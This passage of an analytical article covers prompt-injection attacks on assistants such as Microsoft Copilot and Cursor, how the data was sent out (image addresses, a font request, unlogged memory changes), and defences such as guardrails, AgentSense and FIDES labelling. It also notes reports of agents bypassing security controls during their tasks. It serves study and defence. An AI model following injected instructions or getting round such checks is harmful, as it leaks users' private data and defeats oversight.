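The flaw also affects other companies' products. ForcedLeak is nearly the same attack on another company's agent, CurXecute has the same cause, and Willison had counted similar leaks in a dozen products before EchoLeak. But three of the five disclosures concern Microsoft's assistants, and only ForcedLeak is a full scope violation at another vendor. The cases confirm that other agents can have this weakness, but they don't establish that most do.

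Such cases can't show how common the flaw is, however many there are, because researchers pick a well-known product, look for a way in and publish when they succeed. They seldom write about a failed attempt on a well-built agent. To find out how common the flaw is, someone would have to choose a sample of agents in advance, try the same attacks on all of them and count the failures as well.

The number of disclosures also depends on how hard people look, and looking has become easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Rehberger used Copilot to help him attack Copilot. Embrace The Red recounts that Copilot found a way to send data out by requesting a web font, because the security policy was looser for fonts than for other content. Varonis found its undocumented setting by questioning the assistant. The run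 of Copilot flaws in 2026 may therefore reflect better searching more than worse software, but attackers can use the same methods.

Most of those who found these flaws also sell protection against them. Varonis, for example, ends its account of CoSnitch by offering a product demonstration. This gives them a reason to choose alarming cases and describe them in alarming terms, but it isn't a reason to doubt that the flaws exist. Cursor acknowledged CurXecute in its own advisory, Salesforce changed its product, and Microsoft patched the Copilot flaws. Rehberger reached similar conclusions about Copilot on his personal blog.

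### Demonstrations and thefts

The Copilot disclosures of 2026 show what criminals could do, based on researchers' tests, but they do not report any actual thefts. Microsoft's record lists SearchLeak as not exploited, Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak.

This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. Varonis writes that when Copilot sends out stolen data by fetching a web address, the request looks like any other page fetch, and that a change to Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag. Customers can therefore conclude little from not having seen an alarm. Microsoft is better able to check, because in SearchLeak and all three ReLeak chains the final request to the attacker came from its own systems, where it could look for traces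 of earlier use.

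## Guardrails, redesign and the industry's response

In his technical post, Ravia asked the security community to develop runtime guardrails aimed at specific attack techniques, such as scope violations. Gruss, by contrast, told Goldman that a fix would need "either ad hoc controls, or a new design", and that the new design was the long-term answer. Developers could redesign the models to better distinguish instructions from data, or redesign the applications around them to include mandatory guardrails for every agent.

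Gruss therefore counted some guardrails as redesign, which makes the two proposals hard to tell apart. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, divides defences more clearly, into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as classifiers and special training, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences apply a fixed rule to what the agent does, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the attack.

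### What guardrails inspect

A guardrail can inspect the text a model reads, the answer it writes or the action it is about to take. Cato Networks advertises an "AI-Firewall" that covers all three.

Microsoft's injection classifiers, which failed to stop EchoLeak, inspected incoming text. Vissers writes in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* that most guardrails sort text into "safe" and "unsafe" by looking for wording that resembles known attacks. Aim's email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague, so it contained little that such a filter would detect. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, and a classifier needs a great many examples because attackers can vary the topic, phrasing, tone and language. More data would help, but the same sentence can be an honest request in one email and an attack in another.

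A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate text, such as an employee's "ignore my previous email." *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test for this problem called NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. It also describes DataFilter, which compares outside text with the user's request and tries to remove only the injected part. The request gives the filter some of the information it needs, since whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on what the user wanted.

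Filters do badly against attackers who adapt to them. Vissers, writing for the security company Blue41, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich found that attackers could bypass guardrails "across the board".

Several companies now sell guardrails that check actions instead. Capsule Security's product assesses each step just before the agent takes it, then allows, flags or blocks it. *Capsule Security launches AI shield to stop rogue acts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a response time of 71 milliseconds and 98% accuracy on StepShield, a test that Capsule calls independent. According to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026), Sweet Security's product learns what is normal for each application and agent from over a billion events a day, and treats anything else as unauthorised.

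An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a guardrail with 98% accuracy. That figure may combine missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many attacks get through. If a guardrail misses 2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails has a 64% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a persistent attacker can improve those odds by learning from each failure.

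Checking for unusual behaviour has a different weakness, because an attack can look like normal work. An office assistant normally searches mail, opens files and writes answers on almost any subject, and EchoLeak made Copilot do little beyond that. Copilot's answer sent the private data out in the address of an image. Copilot didn't need to call a tool to send the data, so a guardrail that watched only for unusual tool use could have missed it.

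### From Aim's guardrail to AgentSense

Ravia's post names one product that readers can use to protect themselves, Aim's own real-time guardrail. He writes that it "could be used to protect all AI agents and RAG applications" but gives no test results. He also says that existing public guardrails don't stop scope violations. Aim stood to gain from persuading readers that other companies' protection was inadequate, so the claim about its own product needs separate evidence.

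Cato has kept developing the idea since it bought Aim. On 17 November 2026 Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, a guardrail that it called a "patented breakthrough". It said AgentSense would stop harmful actions before an agent carried them out. *Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, gives the fullest description of the method. AgentSense continuously follows an agent's actions and checks whether its decisions and results match what the user originally intended. It analyses how untrusted content affects the agent's behaviour instead of looking for known attacks, so Cato says it can counter new ones.

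This approach is better than filtering emails by their wording. When an outside email refers to internal information, a guardrail with access to the user's request can at least check whether the request called for that information. But it still has to infer what the user wanted from a short and often vague request. If an employee tells an agent to "deal with" a supplier's email, they could mean almost any action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, describes other methods that check an agent's actions against the user's task, so the general idea isn't unique to Cato.

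Cato launched the product with a public contest that offered $10,000 to each of the first three people who could divert a protected agent from its task by planting instructions in the material it was working on. According to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese report, Cato planned to use any weaknesses contestants found to improve the product, which it was already supplying to licensed customers.

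No winner is on record. Cawley (2026), in *This security company is offering $10,000*, described the prize as still open six days after the contest began, and 商傳媒 did so the next day. A lack of winners would be weak evidence that AgentSense works, because skilled attackers may not have tried, and a method that defeats a commercial guardrail could be worth more than $10,000 to a criminal. The contest also rewards only successful attacks, so a guardrail that blocked nearly everything would do well. Customers would need to know how often AgentSense blocks an agent's legitimate work, which Cato's prize announcement doesn't include.

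### Separating instructions from data inside the model

One of the redesigns Gruss had in mind would change the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes an example called StruQ, in which the application sends instructions and data through separate channels and developers train the model to follow only the instruction channel. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it, so it depends on the vendor.

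Kolluri and colleagues class this kind of training as probabilistic because an attacker can still search for wording that defeats what the model learned. That fits David C's doubts about a complete fix inside the model, and it makes the part of Gruss's proposal about applications more promising than the rest.

### FIDES, a redesign of the application

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such redesign in detail. The paper, by Microsoft researchers, appeared in May 2025, the month the company finished repairing EchoLeak. The researchers designed their system, FIDES, on the assumption that a hidden instruction may fool the model, so it limits what the agent can do afterwards.

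FIDES attaches labels to every piece of data the agent handles. One label records whether the data are trusted, and another records who may read them. When the agent produces something new, it gets the combined label of everything that went into it. If z comes from x and y, the rule is

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, called a "join", picks the more restrictive result. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

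In the earlier example, a finance manager asks about pay rises and budget reviews. If only the manager and the head of personnel may read the salary file, the labels would be as follows.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The salary file | Yes | The manager and the head of personnel |
| The outside email | No | Anyone |
| Whatever the model writes after reading all three | No | The manager and the head of personnel |

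Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. An action with serious consequences, such as deleting a file, may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The agent may send data out if no untrusted text influenced that decision, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Here the email has influenced the model and the attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the software blocks the agent from sending the salaries without needing to recognise the email as an attack.

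The policy would stop EchoLeak only if it also covered images in the answer, because the data leaked when the browser loaded one. A developer who forgot that loading an image can send data would leave that route open.

These rules would make an agent nearly useless if every outside email restricted everything that followed. FIDES therefore lets the model that plans the agent's next step handle an email without reading it. The software stores the text in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The planning model can also question a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the text but has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a short list. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023. If the planning model needs the full text, FIDES lets it read the email but then blocks the agent from taking some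 actions.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, another 2025 design, is stricter. Kolluri and colleagues explain that it works out the agent's steps from the user's trusted request, and that what the agent finds along the way can't change them. This suits a request to send a named file to a named colleague, but not "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the agent can't know which steps to take until it has read the list. FIDES can attempt such a request, but must then restrict its later actions.

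### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for how agents handle injected instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes AgentDojo as a set of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, such as scheduling a meeting. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the attacker's instructions.

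With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the test. When the researchers turned the policy checks off, practical attacks were possible against every design they compared, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from the fixed policy rules, and hiding text from the planning model mainly let the agent do more work within them.

How much the checks reduce an agent's usefulness depends on what it is compared with. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. But Kolluri and colleagues write that designs of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL, can lower the completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with agents that have no such restrictions.

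Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison with unrestricted agents unfair, because companies rarely let agents act without supervision. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, asks for the user's approval before using a tool for anything other than reading. Fixed rules can show that some of those actions are safe, so the agent needs to ask less often. In their AgentDojo tests, even a basic version of the method cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

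Prudentia, an improved agent, knows the policies and takes them into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve actions, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Part of the improvement comes from letting the user endorse a document once. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trustworthy instead of approving ten separate actions.

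Endorsement could bring the original problem back, because Aim wrote its email to look like a routine office guide, and an employee who endorsed it would remove the protection. Costa and colleagues counted approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each action, so their results measure convenience and don't show whether people would make good decisions. They also warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire users out.

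The guarantee also depends on correct labels. A company can easily label email from outside as untrusted, but an employee may save a supplier's document in an internal folder, where software could label it as the company's own. The rules don't make an agent's answers accurate, either. A misleading email can still produce a misleading summary, even if the agent can't send data to the attacker.

A company that doesn't want to track every piece of data can use a simpler rule. Willison suggests not giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at once, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar limit, in which software outside the model gives the agent only the tools its task requires. These limits require much less tracking than FIDES, but they also restrict more of what an agent can do.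 For example, an assistant that can't read outside email while it has access to company files is safe from EchoLeak, but it also can't compare a supplier's emailed quotation with last year's budget.

### The industry's answer

Public evidence suggests that Microsoft has not applied a rule like FIDES's throughout Copilot. The ReLeak attacks, which Cato published in December 2026, again used an outside email to make Copilot send out internal data. A fully enforced rule on where data could go should have stopped them, whatever the email's wording. Microsoft's researchers had published a way to enforce such a rule more than a year earlier, but a method that works on 97 test tasks may be hard to apply to a product that searches a whole company's mail and files.

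By October 2026 Microsoft was advising customers not to rely on models to behave well. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* that the company had introduced tools, including a "Guardian Agent", for treating agents as insider threats. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or lets someone else misuse it.

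The comparison fits EchoLeak in one important respect, since an outsider exploited Copilot's legitimate access to the employee's files. Companies already limit what any one employee can do, which helps whether the employee is dishonest or has been deceived. But Shlomo Kramer (2026), Cato's chief executive, had written in August in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity* that a human insider acts over days or weeks, while an agent can take thousands of actions in a much shorter time. That difference favours automatic controls, which Cato sells, over human supervision.

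NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, a system that moves the controls further from the agent by running them on separate, isolated hardware. Sentry decides on agents' requests for access and contains threats. An attacker who takes over an agent should find these controls harder to switch off. Isolation doesn't help, though, if a control approves an action because the agent has permission to take it, and Copilot had permission to read the files that EchoLeak exposed.

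These products support Gruss's call for mandatory controls outside the model, but his warning isn't the only reason for them. NVIDIA cites recent incidents in which agents bypassed security controls while carrying out their assigned tasks. Companies may buy the same product because they worry about an agent exceeding its instructions or about prompt injection hidden in a stranger's email, so sales don't show how seriously they take prompt injection in particular.

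### Were companies too afraid to use agents?

Gruss told Goldman in June 2025 that "every Fortune 500 I know is terrified of getting agents to production". He said most organisations were only experimenting, and that flaws like EchoLeak "prevent innovation". He based this on the companies he knew, and as an executive at a security start-up he was likely to meet companies that were worried about security.

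His own example also complicates the claim. Goldman's article treats Microsoft 365 Copilot as an AI agent and calls it one of the most widely used generative AI assistants, so many organisations had evidently already let it read their mail and files. Gruss may have been thinking of agents that act more independently, such as the coding agents he mentioned, but the boundary isn't clear, and EchoLeak required only an assistant that could search and answer questions.

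Some support for him came three months later. The headline of Goldman (2025), *‘Every copilot pilot gets stuck in pilot’*, came from a joke by Brian Vecci of Varonis at a conference panel on data security and innovation. Vecci meant that companies weren't moving from pilots, or small trials, to full use. Varonis sells data security, so Vecci had the same kind of interest as Gruss.

By late 2026, however, Kramer was describing companies that let agents take part in decisions that affect revenue and customer relationships. In the same remarks, reported by 商傳媒, he compared controls on agents to internal financial controls. In the previous five months, Capsule, Sweet Security, NVIDIA and Microsoft had introduced products for supervising agents as they work. Suppliers probably wouldn't have built so many if large companies were still refusing to use agents, but product launches don't show how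 many agents companies use or what those agents can access. Gruss's account of fear in June 2025 may have been accurate for his customers, but that fear doesn't seem to have kept businesses away from agents for long.
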